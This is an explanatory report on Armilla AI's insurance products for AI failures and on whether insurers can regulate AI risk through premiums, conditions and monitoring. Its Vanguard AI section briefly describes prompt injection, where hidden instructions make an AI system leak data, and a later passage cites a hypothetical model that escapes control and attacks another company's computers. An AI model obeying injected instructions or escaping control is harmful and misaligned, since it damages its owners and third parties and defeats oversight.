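# Insurance as a way to govern AI risk: the debate around Armilla AI

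## What does Armilla insure, and when does it pay?

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sells insurance against the losses they cause when they perform badly. Most of the failures it covers are ordinary commercial ones, such as a shop's chatbot promising refunds that the shop does not offer, or a lending model starting to approve the wrong applicants. The company also features in a larger debate over whether insurers could act as private regulators of AI. Without any new law, an insurer can charge a careless customer more or refuse cover until the customer fixes a fault. Cyber insurance is the usual precedent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of insurers' public positions on AI, cites research by Talesh on how cyber insurers became de facto regulators by turning contested risks into standards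 for deciding whom to cover. How far AI insurers could do the same depends first on what their policies cover.

Suppose a software firm sells a customer-service chatbot to retailers and fears that one of them will sue over the chatbot's mistakes. The firm's broker approaches Armilla, and Armilla's staff examine the chatbot and decide whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers call this decision underwriting. The price is the premium, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. The firm pays the first part of any loss (the deductible), and the policy will also contain exclusions, which specify kinds of loss it does not cover.

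If the retailer wins, the money comes from insurers, not from Armilla. Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), which designs, prices and sells policies using insurers' capital. Its current home page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, lists Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex as the insurers behind it. The cover is provided through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many separate insurers, where a firm authorized to write policies on their behalf is called a coverholder. Those insurers can share their own losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. According to the disclaimer on Armilla's website, American customers buy the policies as "surplus lines" cover, from insurers that state insurance departments generally neither license nor supervise.

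Most firms of this kind already have cyber insurance and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in technology services. Many of these policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. The industry calls this silent cover. Armilla sells affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. Older policies that do mention AI may offer little cover for it. A broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that a general policy with a $5 million limit might allow only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities (*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, 2025, republished by Armilla). The law firm Fenwick reports in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that some insurers have begun to exclude AI.

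Much of the demand seems to come from the customers of AI firms. In *AI Insurance* (2026), Armilla describes a voice-agent start-up that needed cover before a call centre's procurement team would clear its contract, and a seller of image and video models that needed copyright cover to close its first seven-figure deal. Armilla also says it can put cover in place within 24 hours. That is convenient for a firm with a contract waiting, but a little hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it prices each risk from a technical review of the system.

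### From testing models to insuring them

Armilla was founded in 2020, according to Lloyd's *Armilla AI*, and started out testing AI models. The University of Toronto's *Armilla AI* describes a platform that let large companies vet models and the data behind them within hours. The company later added insurance to stand behind its test results. By December 2023 it had launched a performance warranty called Armilla Guaranteed, backed by Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, according to PR Newswire's *RAI Institute Partners with Armilla AI* (2023).

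In the same year Armilla joined the tenth cohort of the Lloyd's Lab, an accelerator for insurance start-ups. Lloyd's reports that Armilla designed the warranty and a liability policy there, and secured more capital from Lloyd's insurers. An older version of the profile still described Armilla as an assurance and audit business and marked its status as an MGA "planned". Chaucer and Greenlight Re, two of the insurers carrying the risks that Armilla assesses, then invested in the company's C$4.5 million seed round in February 2024, according to the law firm Torys in *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding* (2024).

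Chaucer later sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder, which Armilla says it became in 2024. The two launched the liability policy on 30 April 2025. The policy grew out of the warranty because customers wanted broader protection, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It was first offered to insureds in the United States, for claims anywhere in the world. Armilla calls itself the first Lloyd's coverholder devoted to AI liability. The underlying idea is older. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that Munich Re has insured against model underperformance since 2018, though nobody marketed the product as AI insurance at the time.

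In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla combined their products under the name Vanguard AI. Chaucer said at the launch that its own policy covers breaches, ransomware, outages and failures of technology services, while Armilla's covers losses from a model's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. For incidents that involve both, the two companies agreed rules in advance for dividing a claim according to the harm. They did not include the rules in the announcement, and the boundary is hard to draw. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system then leaks data or does something its owner did not want. Leung and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this counts as unauthorised access to a computer system under a cyber policy.

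### The warranty and the liability policy

Under a warranty, the seller of an AI system promises that the system will meet agreed performance measures, such as accuracy. If it misses them, the customer receives compensation, whether or not anybody has sued. Liability insurance pays when a third party, meaning someone other than the policyholder and the insurer, makes a claim against the policyholder. It covers the policyholder's legal costs and any damages or settlement the policyholder owes.

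One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet*, circulated in June 2024, gives the most detailed public terms for the warranty. The insured party is the buyer of the model. There is no deductible, the premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription price, and the limit is the model's annual cost. A company paying $200,000 a year for a model would pay $6,000 to $10,000 for the warranty and could recover at most $200,000. Armilla's assessment costs another $10,000 to $20,000, although several buyers of the same model can rely on one assessment. The warranty is close to a money-back guarantee. A bank that lost millions by following bad credit scores would get back no more than the software's annual price. Before claiming, the buyer must notify the vendor and give it time to repair the fault.

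The exclusions are long, and most of them tie the promise to the system that Armilla tested. The warranty does not respond if:

- the buyer feeds the model missing, inaccurate or misleading data, judged against the data used in the assessment;
- the buyer uses the model outside its intended purpose or stated limitations;
- the vendor modifies the model in a way that changes its performance;
- the failure comes from a cyber-attack or adversarial attack, or from an incident that the buyer's cyber policy covers;
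- the hosting system is down, or the fault lies in processing steps outside the vendor's agreement;
- the cause is war, terrorism, disease or another event of that kind.

These are sample terms from 2024, and later warranties may be more generous. In November 2025 Armilla insured a loan-decision model made by MKIII, which serves credit unions. The warranty compensates for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla has verified (Armilla AI, 2025). The announcement does not mention the subscription price as a ceiling. The backers may also have changed. *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* lists Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re, while *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* lists only Chaucer and Greenlight Re.

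Armilla AI currently describes six kinds of cover under its liability policy: financial loss to third parties from a model's errors; claims over the model's outputs, such as defamation; mistakes by AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions; privacy leaks that involve no breach; damage to other people's property; and the defence costs and fines that follow a regulatory investigation. A company that loses money through its own AI agent, with nobody else harmed and no regulator involved, does not obviously have a claim under any of them. It is less clear whether the policy covers copyright. In its June 2026 article, Armilla promises cover for intellectual-property infringement in generated content, but the home page's summary of the six covers does not mention it.

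Armilla's coverage is up to $25 million in total for each insured company and up to $5 million for each model. The $25 million figure is quoted more often, sometimes as "$25 million or more", as in the Vanguard AI announcement. But on these terms, a business that depends on a single chatbot can get at most $5 million of cover for it.

### What counts as a failure

When the liability policy came out in 2025, it paid for an AI tool's mistake only if the insurer judged that the tool had performed below initial expectations. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, explained in the Financial Times article that the company first assesses how likely a model is to get worse, then pays out if it does. The company gave the example of a chatbot that at first gave correct information 95% of the time and later only 85%.

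A chatbot that is right 95% of the time makes 500 errors in 10,000 answers. If its accuracy drops to 85%, it makes 1,500, and the policy could pay because errors have tripled. At 95%, a customer harmed by one of the 500 errors may still have a valid legal claim against the company, but the company pays that claim itself because the chatbot is performing as expected. The example doesn't settle whether, at 85%, the policy pays for claims arising from all 1,500 errors or only the extra 1,000, and there is no way to tell from an individual wrong answer whether it is one of the extra ones.

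Armilla and the press most often illustrate the risk with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, as another page on the website made clear, and the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

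Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot "was found to have performed worse than expected". That condition does a great deal of work. The tribunal had a screenshot of one conversation. It had no figures on how often the chatbot was right, and Air Canada disclosed nothing about what kind of system it was. If somebody had simply written the wrong answer into a script, the chatbot would have been wrong on this point from its first day, and its performance would never have declined. An overall accuracy figure could also hide the fault. If one question in fifty concerned bereavement fares, the chatbot could get every one of them wrong and lose only two percentage points. (The sum at stake was also so small that a commercial deductible would probably have absorbed it. The same error repeated to thousands of passengers would be another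 matter.)

Air Canada was liable because its chatbot gave one passenger a careless answer, but according to Armilla, a payout under the 2025 policy depended on the chatbot's record over many answers.

Armilla's later descriptions are broader. In January 2026, when it raised the limit to $25 million, Armilla AI (2026) called the policy "all-risks" and said that it covered third-party losses from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system produces as if it were true; drift is a gradual loss of accuracy.) Because underperformance is now only one item in the list, a single costly hallucination could seemingly qualify. The current home page also suggests this. In one illustration, which closely resembles the Air Canada case, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that does not exist and customers bring a class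 action. The insurance pays, and the illustration includes no accuracy threshold. Another illustration does include one, with a purchasing agent falling below an order-accuracy "Model Metric" set out in its insurance policy.

It is not clear that the trigger has changed. Another current page, *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, still ties five of the six covers to "underperformance", but it gives errors and hallucinations as examples, which could support either reading. The April 2025 launch announcement, *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*, was similarly imprecise. None of this is contract language, and under Armilla's disclaimer, descriptions on its website do not modify any actual policy. Most likely, the cover has widened and some policies still set a numerical threshold, but only the wording of an issued policy could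 settle the question.

The difference matters for the argument about regulation. Under the narrow trigger, the insurer pays for losses from deterioration, and the customer pays for the errors everyone expected. Under the broad trigger, the insurer pays for both, so it has a reason to care whether the expected error rate is 5% or 1%.

### How others cite Armilla

People who write about AI insurance often cite Armilla as proof that someone will sell it. Leung and colleagues trace the market for affirmative AI liability cover to two events in 2025, Armilla's launch in April and the emergence of a competitor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in July. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged from public materials that Armilla claims its liability policy covers 30 of the threats, compared with 44 for AIUC and 12 for Munich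 Re's older performance guarantee. These counts are deliberately generous because the researchers accepted a threat's mention on a product page as evidence of cover. They warn that counts based on policy wording would be substantially lower. Thaler (2025) reported in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* that the company also says it can price such risks without years of claims data. Whether it can do so is a separate question from whether it can find buyers, and a more doubtful one.

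The same survey is evidence of how small the market is. Leung and colleagues found only 14 affirmative products, mostly from MGAs such as Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Vouch that depend on other companies' capital. Armilla's launch announcements give no premium income and no number of policies sold or claims paid, so an outsider cannot tell how much business lies behind the $25 million limit. New sellers do keep arriving. Cowbell began offering smaller businesses a standalone policy for AI agents in November 2026, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. But much of the exposure still falls across older kinds of insurance, as Snape (2026) reported in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*

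Armilla's marketing cites a Geneva Association survey in which nine in ten of 600 corporate insurance buyers indicated a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, is more cautious about what businesses will pay for. He thinks they recognise the exposure, but that discussing potential losses and insurance budgets is harder. Snape (2026) reports in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* that the cover may not sell until losses occur.

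## How could an insurer make its customers' AI safer?

If AI cover does sell, it will shift the cost of failures from the firms that cause them to insurers, but that alone won't prevent failures. The hope is that insurers could also regulate AI, because once they have collected a premium, they save money on every claim they avoid. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers in general can gather and use information about risk better than governments can. Insurers also have more reason to get it right, according to the Cato Institute's condensed version of the paper. An insurer that sets its premiums badly loses money, while a government agency that misjudges a danger does not pay for the harm.

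Anat Lior applied the idea to AI in the article *Insuring AI* (2021). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout tried to work out when it should succeed. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurer that competes with Armilla. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, AIUC did not pay for it, and the conclusions are more cautious than one might expect from someone who works in AI insurance.

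### What an insurer can do

Before agreeing to cover the chatbot seller, an insurer can audit the chatbot, much as pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. Testers would measure how often the chatbot is wrong and try to provoke it into misbehaving. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AIUC-led plan for the AI insurance market, recommends that insurers carry out or require such tests and use the scores to set prices.

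The premium is the tool economists like best. If firms with better safeguards pay less, each firm can compare the discount with the cost of a safeguard and decide whether to adopt it. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken this to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on other people. A government rule usually requires the same safeguard of every firm, including those for which it costs more than it is worth.

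Insurers can make important safeguards a condition of cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by its policyholders, requires the American nuclear operators it insures to join an industry body that inspects their plants. An insurer covering a chatbot might similarly require a person to approve any refund above a certain amount.

An insurer can keep monitoring its customers after a policy takes effect. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurers track their driving in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and they became 30% safer still while monitored. The study thus distinguishes attracting careful customers from making customers more careful, which insurers' own success stories tend not to do. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with the companies behind the underlying models to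 check that a policyholder's controls are still in place.

The deductible gives the customer a stake in avoiding losses. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* is the main sceptical work, object that a deductible is simply the absence of insurance. Trout thinks they have a point, but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

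After a loss, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms or lied in its application. Checking only the applications of customers who file claims is much cheaper than checking everybody's, and the threat of refusal gives every customer a reason to be truthful. But insurers also have an incentive to ask vague questions and later treat the answers as lies. Ben-Shahar and Logue leave that problem to the courts.

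Insurers can also affect a whole industry at once by paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. Fire insurance is the classic precedent. A fire-resistant house protects the houses beside it, but its owner gets none of that benefit and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street does benefit. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The association's model codes become law only where a state or city adopts them. Most do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and price policies accordingly.

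Car insurers, similarly, have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. Its crash-test ratings influence how manufacturers design cars. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that such work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It is hard to say how much it contributed, because roads, medicine and traffic law also improved.

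Lobbying can also increase risk. In the long run insurers need risk, because nobody would buy insurance in a world without accidents. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers therefore have reasons to work together to keep risks high, and could use their political influence to do it. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this, and that most of what insurers do is aimed at reducing risk.

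### Moral hazard and the firm that cannot pay

All these tools have to overcome moral hazard, which means that a firm has less reason to avoid mistakes if its insurer will pay for them. The sceptics' main complaint is that insurers' efforts mostly repair the damage that cover has done. Suppose that buying cover raises a firm's accidents from 100 to 120, and the insurer's inspections then bring them down to 105. The inspections work, but the public would have been safer if the firm had not been insured.

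Trout accepts this as the right test. It concerns the net regulatory effect, which is the harm that the insurer's efforts prevent minus the harm from moral hazard, the carelessness that cover creates. This effect can be positive only if the firm's incentives were already flawed. A firm that bore the full cost of its accidents and judged the risks correctly would already take every precaution worth taking, so an insurer could not improve on that.

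The textbook case of a bad incentive is the judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. For example, a firm with $10 million in assets might have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm. A precaution costing $300,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose no more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from $200,000 a year to $100,000. The firm will not take the precaution because it would cost $200,000 a year more than it saved the firm.

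Full insurance can reverse that choice, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost, including the cost of any precaution it takes. A fair premium here equals the expected harm, and the flat premium equals the fair premium for a careless firm.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 | $400,000 | Declines it |
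| Full cover, fair premium | $2 million | $1.3 million | Takes it |
| Full cover, flat premium | $2 million | $2.3 million | Declines it |

With a fair premium, taking care cuts the premium by $1 million, which leaves the firm $700,000 better off after paying for the precaution. A flat premium offers no discount for taking care, and the insurance also removes the weak incentive the firm had when its own assets were at risk.

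The table also shows why this firm would never buy full cover voluntarily. Being uninsured and careless costs it $200,000 a year, while its lowest cost with full cover is $1.3 million. The firm would need an outside incentive to outweigh the $1.1 million difference. A government could provide one by making insurance compulsory, and Trout cites research on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's study of drilling firms, as evidence that such mandates can improve outcomes. For frontier AI, Trout favours a mandate limited to catastrophic risks. Customers could also provide an incentive by withholding contracts worth more than $1.1 million a year in profit until the firm was insured.

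Armilla's business depends largely on customers making this demand. Customer demand works less well when the people at risk are not the customers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives the example of a model that escapes control and attacks an unrelated company's computers. The model's users suffer no harm, so they have little reason to pay more for a safer one. Weil would therefore require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance will probably not work without legal liability, since a firm that doesn't have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure.

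The policy's limit also affects whether a firm takes care. Suppose the firm buys $5 million of cover, the most Armilla offers for a single model. An accident would still wipe out the firm's assets. Taking care would save it $100,000 in expected losses and $50,000 in premium, which is less than the precaution costs. In this example, the limit has to exceed $20 million before care pays for itself. But larger limits create more moral hazard if the premium does not depend on how careful the customer is, so raising the limit improves safety only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones.

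If the harm were only $1 million and everything else stayed the same, the firm could pay in full, so its own losses would match the harm it caused. It would make the right decision about precautions without an insurer, and cover could only weaken its incentives. Most of the failures that Armilla insures are closer to this case than to the first. Trout finds "much less potential" for insurers to reduce harm when the risks are small or the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. If a chatbot misleads a shopper about refunds, for example, the shopper can complain, sue or shop somewhere else.

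One exception arises when buyers cannot tell a reliable AI product from an unreliable one, as is often the case. The makers of reliable products then have trouble charging for their extra care. Trout thinks insurers can help by certifying or guaranteeing a product, since they lose money if they are wrong. Armilla's original warranty was a guarantee of this kind.

The companies that build the most advanced models have worse incentives than the typical chatbot seller. They are racing for a very large market, and when one pays for safety research, its rivals share the benefit. An accident at one company could ruin the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did to American nuclear power. Trout therefore sees the greatest opportunity in catastrophic risks from frontier AI, which insurers are least willing to cover.

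### The record elsewhere

Both sides agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often, and the sceptics have good evidence. Trout cites work by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong signs of moral hazard when more drivers took out car insurance. Baker and Griffith studied the insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits, and found that they often did nothing to meaningfully limit misconduct. Abraham and Schwarcz collected cases of insurers underpricing risk to win market share and helping customers hide information.

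Talesh found that insurers covering employers against employees' discrimination claims mostly coached them in how to avoid being sued, and did much less to make workplaces fairer. This is perhaps the most worrying finding for AI, because a liability insurer can reduce successful claims either by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove, and will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. An AI insurer could, for instance, tell a retailer to put a disclaimer under every chatbot answer and keep fewer records of conversations. The retailer might then lose fewer lawsuits even if the chatbot misled just as many people.

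Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect something similar with AI because it has happened in cyber insurance. They also report that most cyber premiums depend on a company's revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its security may pay no less. This is the flat premium in the table. Trout replies that even a crude premium rises as a firm expands a risky activity, which discourages it from doing too much. That seems right, but a crude premium gives the firm no reason to make each use of the system safer.

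The best precedent for Trout's side is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, so arguing about blame did little to reduce payouts. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits the insurers, although factories were changing in other ways at the time. Ben-Shahar and Logue report more direct evidence that premiums based on past injuries improved safety, especially at larger firms. AI liability is much less clear. Trout argues that stricter and simpler liability rules would push AI insurers towards preventing harm, because lawyers would have less to argue about.

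### Does Armilla's cover change what customers do?

In Armilla's version of the argument, insurance rewards AI assurance, meaning the outside testing, auditing and certification of AI systems. Dawson and Wahl (2026) describe the process in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, on Armilla's website. The company examines evidence from tests and certificates, including whether a customer follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It takes this evidence into account when setting the price and terms, so a firm that has invested in good controls should get a better deal.

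Dawson and Wahl cite in support a paper on AI insurance by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology. In their summary, Bogen and Park treat private insurance as an alternative form of governance in which three professions decide what is insurable. Actuaries estimate how likely and how costly failures are, often from proxies because there are few past losses. Lawyers define the limits of cover. Underwriters apply these estimates and limits to each applicant, and can require particular controls. Bogen and Park expect the requirements for getting and keeping cover to influence how the whole field develops. This is a plausible account of how insurers could gain power over AI firms, but it does not establish that they would use that power to make the firms' systems safer.

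The nearest thing to evidence about Armilla comes from a panel that the trade body techUK held in February 2026. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) includes Armilla's written answers, published after the panel. Armilla said it had turned down some applicants because their controls were too immature and it could not confidently assess the risks of what they were doing. It said it often refers such firms to advisers, lawyers or software suppliers who can help them become insurable.

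That is a real condition of cover, and some of those firms may have improved. But when Armilla turns away a risky applicant, its own customers become safer on average even though no AI system has become safer. The applicant may launch its product uninsured or find a less demanding insurer. Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh told the same panel that companies buying cyber insurance had often switched to less demanding insurers. A retailer that wants proof of insurance from its chatbot supplier may not care much how strict the insurer was.

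There appears to be no public example of a firm repairing an AI system to get Armilla's cover or a lower premium, and there are no public figures comparing customers' failures before and after they bought it. Armilla's promise of cover within 24 hours also leaves applicants little time to fix anything first. The lack of evidence is not a strong reason to think the cover has no effect, because the product is young and insurers rarely publish details about their customers. But Armilla's claim remains a prediction. A convincing test would resemble the study of drivers, tracking the same firms' error rates before and after an insurer began to monitor them.

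Armilla's position as an MGA also complicates the argument. Weil prefers insurers to paid auditors because an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, while a lenient insurer has to pay the resulting claims. But Chaucer and the other insurers provide the capital behind Armilla's policies. An MGA usually earns commission on the policies it sells, and the main penalty for careless underwriting is that its backers may eventually withdraw. That penalty is serious, but it comes later and is less certain than having to pay claims.

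### Whom the insurer answers to

Even a very effective insurer would reduce only its customers' losses. A lending model that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants may produce no claims, because the applicants never find out why they were refused. CSIS objects more broadly that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider any public interest beyond their own results. State insurance regulators check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, but do not usually tell them which risks to cover.

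An insurer may even have reason to oppose reform. Insurers that cover American cities against claims of police misconduct care more about keeping losses predictable than keeping them low, according to the LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*. They are therefore likely to resist changes that would make losses harder to predict, even changes that might reduce misconduct. An AI insurer with years of data on one kind of system might likewise be slow to accept a safer but less familiar one.

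CSIS replies that the realistic alternative to private rules has often been no rules, or laws that were obsolete by the time they passed. This is a fair defence of insurers that set standards, but many are now declining to cover AI losses instead. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude these losses from corporate policies, and CSIS calls the result regulation "by withdrawal".

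In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) thinks insurers' retreat might still do some good, because companies that must pay for AI's mistakes themselves would want better safety standards. That could well be true of a bank or an airline, which has a lot to lose. But the firm with $10 million in assets would still decline the precaution if it were uninsured.

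## Can insurers measure and price AI risk well enough?

An insurer can charge careless firms more only if it can tell which firms are careless and roughly what their failures will cost. Armilla says it can do both without the years of claims data that insurers normally use. Thaler reports that Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the company had tested enough systems to estimate how likely a model is to fail in a given use and how large the resulting losses could be. The failure estimate is much easier to believe than the loss estimate.

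### From an error rate to a price

Before an insurer sells any policies, a test can measure how often a system gets a defined task wrong. If testers ask a chatbot 10,000 typical questions and find 500 wrong answers, the true error rate on such questions is very probably between 4.5% and 5.5%.

To set a premium, the insurer also needs to know how many errors lead to claims and how much a claim costs. Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers a year, 50,000 of them wrong, and the average claim costs $200,000. If one wrong answer in 100,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect to pay $100,000 a year. If only one in a million does, it should expect to pay $10,000. More testing of the chatbot won't show which rate is right, because the rate depends on customers, lawyers and courts.

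Some claims do not involve errors, so a company could be sued over a chatbot that answers every question correctly. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes "digital wiretapping" lawsuits under a 1969 Florida law, and quotes a report that traces many accusations of wrongful data collection to everyday website tools, including chatbots.

Test results also go out of date. Many chatbots run on a foundation model, a general AI model that many companies build products on, and its maker can change it after the test. The insurer AXA XL avoids part of this problem. Its 2024 add-on for generative AI covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not users of services such as ChatGPT, according to CSIS.

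Claims experience would eventually fill the gap, but it accumulates slowly. An insurer that has sold 500 one-year policies, each with a $25 million limit, and has never had a claim can be 95% confident only that the yearly claim rate is no higher than about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of no claims on 500 policies is 0.994^500, or about 5%. If every claim used up the whole limit, the expected loss on each policy could be as high as about $150,000 a year. Most real claims would be far smaller, but an insurer that has never seen one does not know how much smaller. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that claims occur independently and that next year's systems will be like last year's.

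Insurance can still encourage safety when it is somewhat mispriced. If the right premiums are $50,000 for a careful firm and $100,000 for a careless one, but the insurer charges $20,000 and $40,000, the insurer will lose money, but the careless firm can still save $20,000 by improving. It would pay for a $15,000 safeguard but not a $30,000 one, which would have been worthwhile at the right premiums. So Armilla's tests could do some good if they rank systems correctly, even if premiums are too low overall, at least until the losses drive its backers away.

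### What the loss records contain

Public records of AI failures are a poor substitute for claims data. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined two databases for a September 2026 report. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Of 713 incidents, 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. In *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, Hinton (2026) points out that the lawsuits and the documented harm mostly involve different problems. RAND also warns that not all the incidents have been confirmed.

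Insurers can learn little from either count about a retailer whose chatbot invents a refund policy. Most of the lawsuits are against the companies that built the models, over material they copied. Most of the incidents involve false or manipulated content, often made by people who meant to deceive. That leaves 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents for everything else. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely deploy AI "barely register". These companies may seldom cause serious harm, or they may settle complaints quietly. Insurers can't tell which from the databases, and the right premium is very different in each case.

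Insurers also have no reliable count of the chatbots in use. Twenty lawsuits among 1,000 chatbots would justify a much higher premium than twenty among a million. Counts of the lawsuits vary too. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cites more than 700 American cases between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times RAND's total. Its widely quoted growth figure of 978% is for the cumulative number of cases, which can only go up. The data came from Testudo, which sells AI insurance.

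Known losses vary enormously in size. CSIS lists the C$812 award against Air Canada, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, which a court may never award, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It concludes that any premium is a guess. CSIS attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content, but that description does not fit the two biggest completed losses. As S&P Global recounts, a fraudster used a deepfake of a finance chief to trick an Arup employee into sending the money, and Anthropic settled with writers who had accused it of pirating half a million books. An insurer that covered only customer-service chatbots would face a narrower range of losses, though nobody yet knows how narrow.

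Insurers have few AI claims to study, so they have had to ask one another what losses to expect. In *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), the Lloyd’s Market Association reported 144 responses from the Lloyd’s market, through which Armilla sells its cover. Underwriters gave 94% of them. The survey listed 65 ways AI might cause a loss, but only four drew enough answers to analyse. One was a malfunction that takes a company's computers offline. Three-eighths of those who answered thought the loss might reach 15% of a typical policy limit, a quarter said 50%, and another quarter said the full limit. Judging by these fractions, either eight or sixteen people assessed this scenario.

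Many respondents found the questions difficult. The Lloyd's Market Association explains that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little information about it when deciding whom to cover. Yet only 18% of responses rated customers' management of the risk as inadequate. That judgment may be correct, but it is surprisingly confident given how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI.

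### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers once faced the same shortage of data, and the American government expected them to overcome it. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to firms that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly failed, and that AI insurers will fail for the same reasons.

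The data were poor from the start. American companies had to report breaches of personal information, but they could keep most other cyberattacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past losses were a weak guide to future ones. Insurers' own files had gaps too. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers that insurers supplied to oversee an investigation sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain it.

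Inspecting customers' systems would have helped, but large companies' networks are complicated and take experts and money to inspect, so most insurers sent out questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Because the answers revealed so little, most insurers fell back on flat premiums based on revenue and industry.

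Competition made this hard to fix, because an insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a rival with a shorter form. Brokers and clients also pressed for light checks. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, rose far beyond what insurers had predicted, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* describes mispriced premiums as a recurring problem in cyber insurance that often drained insurers' reserves.

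Others judge the period more favorably. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. CSIS says that underwriters' demands determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but later accepts that insurers priced the risk without disciplining it. These accounts can be reconciled, because an insurer can get thousands of firms to buy a safeguard without checking that any of them has set it up properly.

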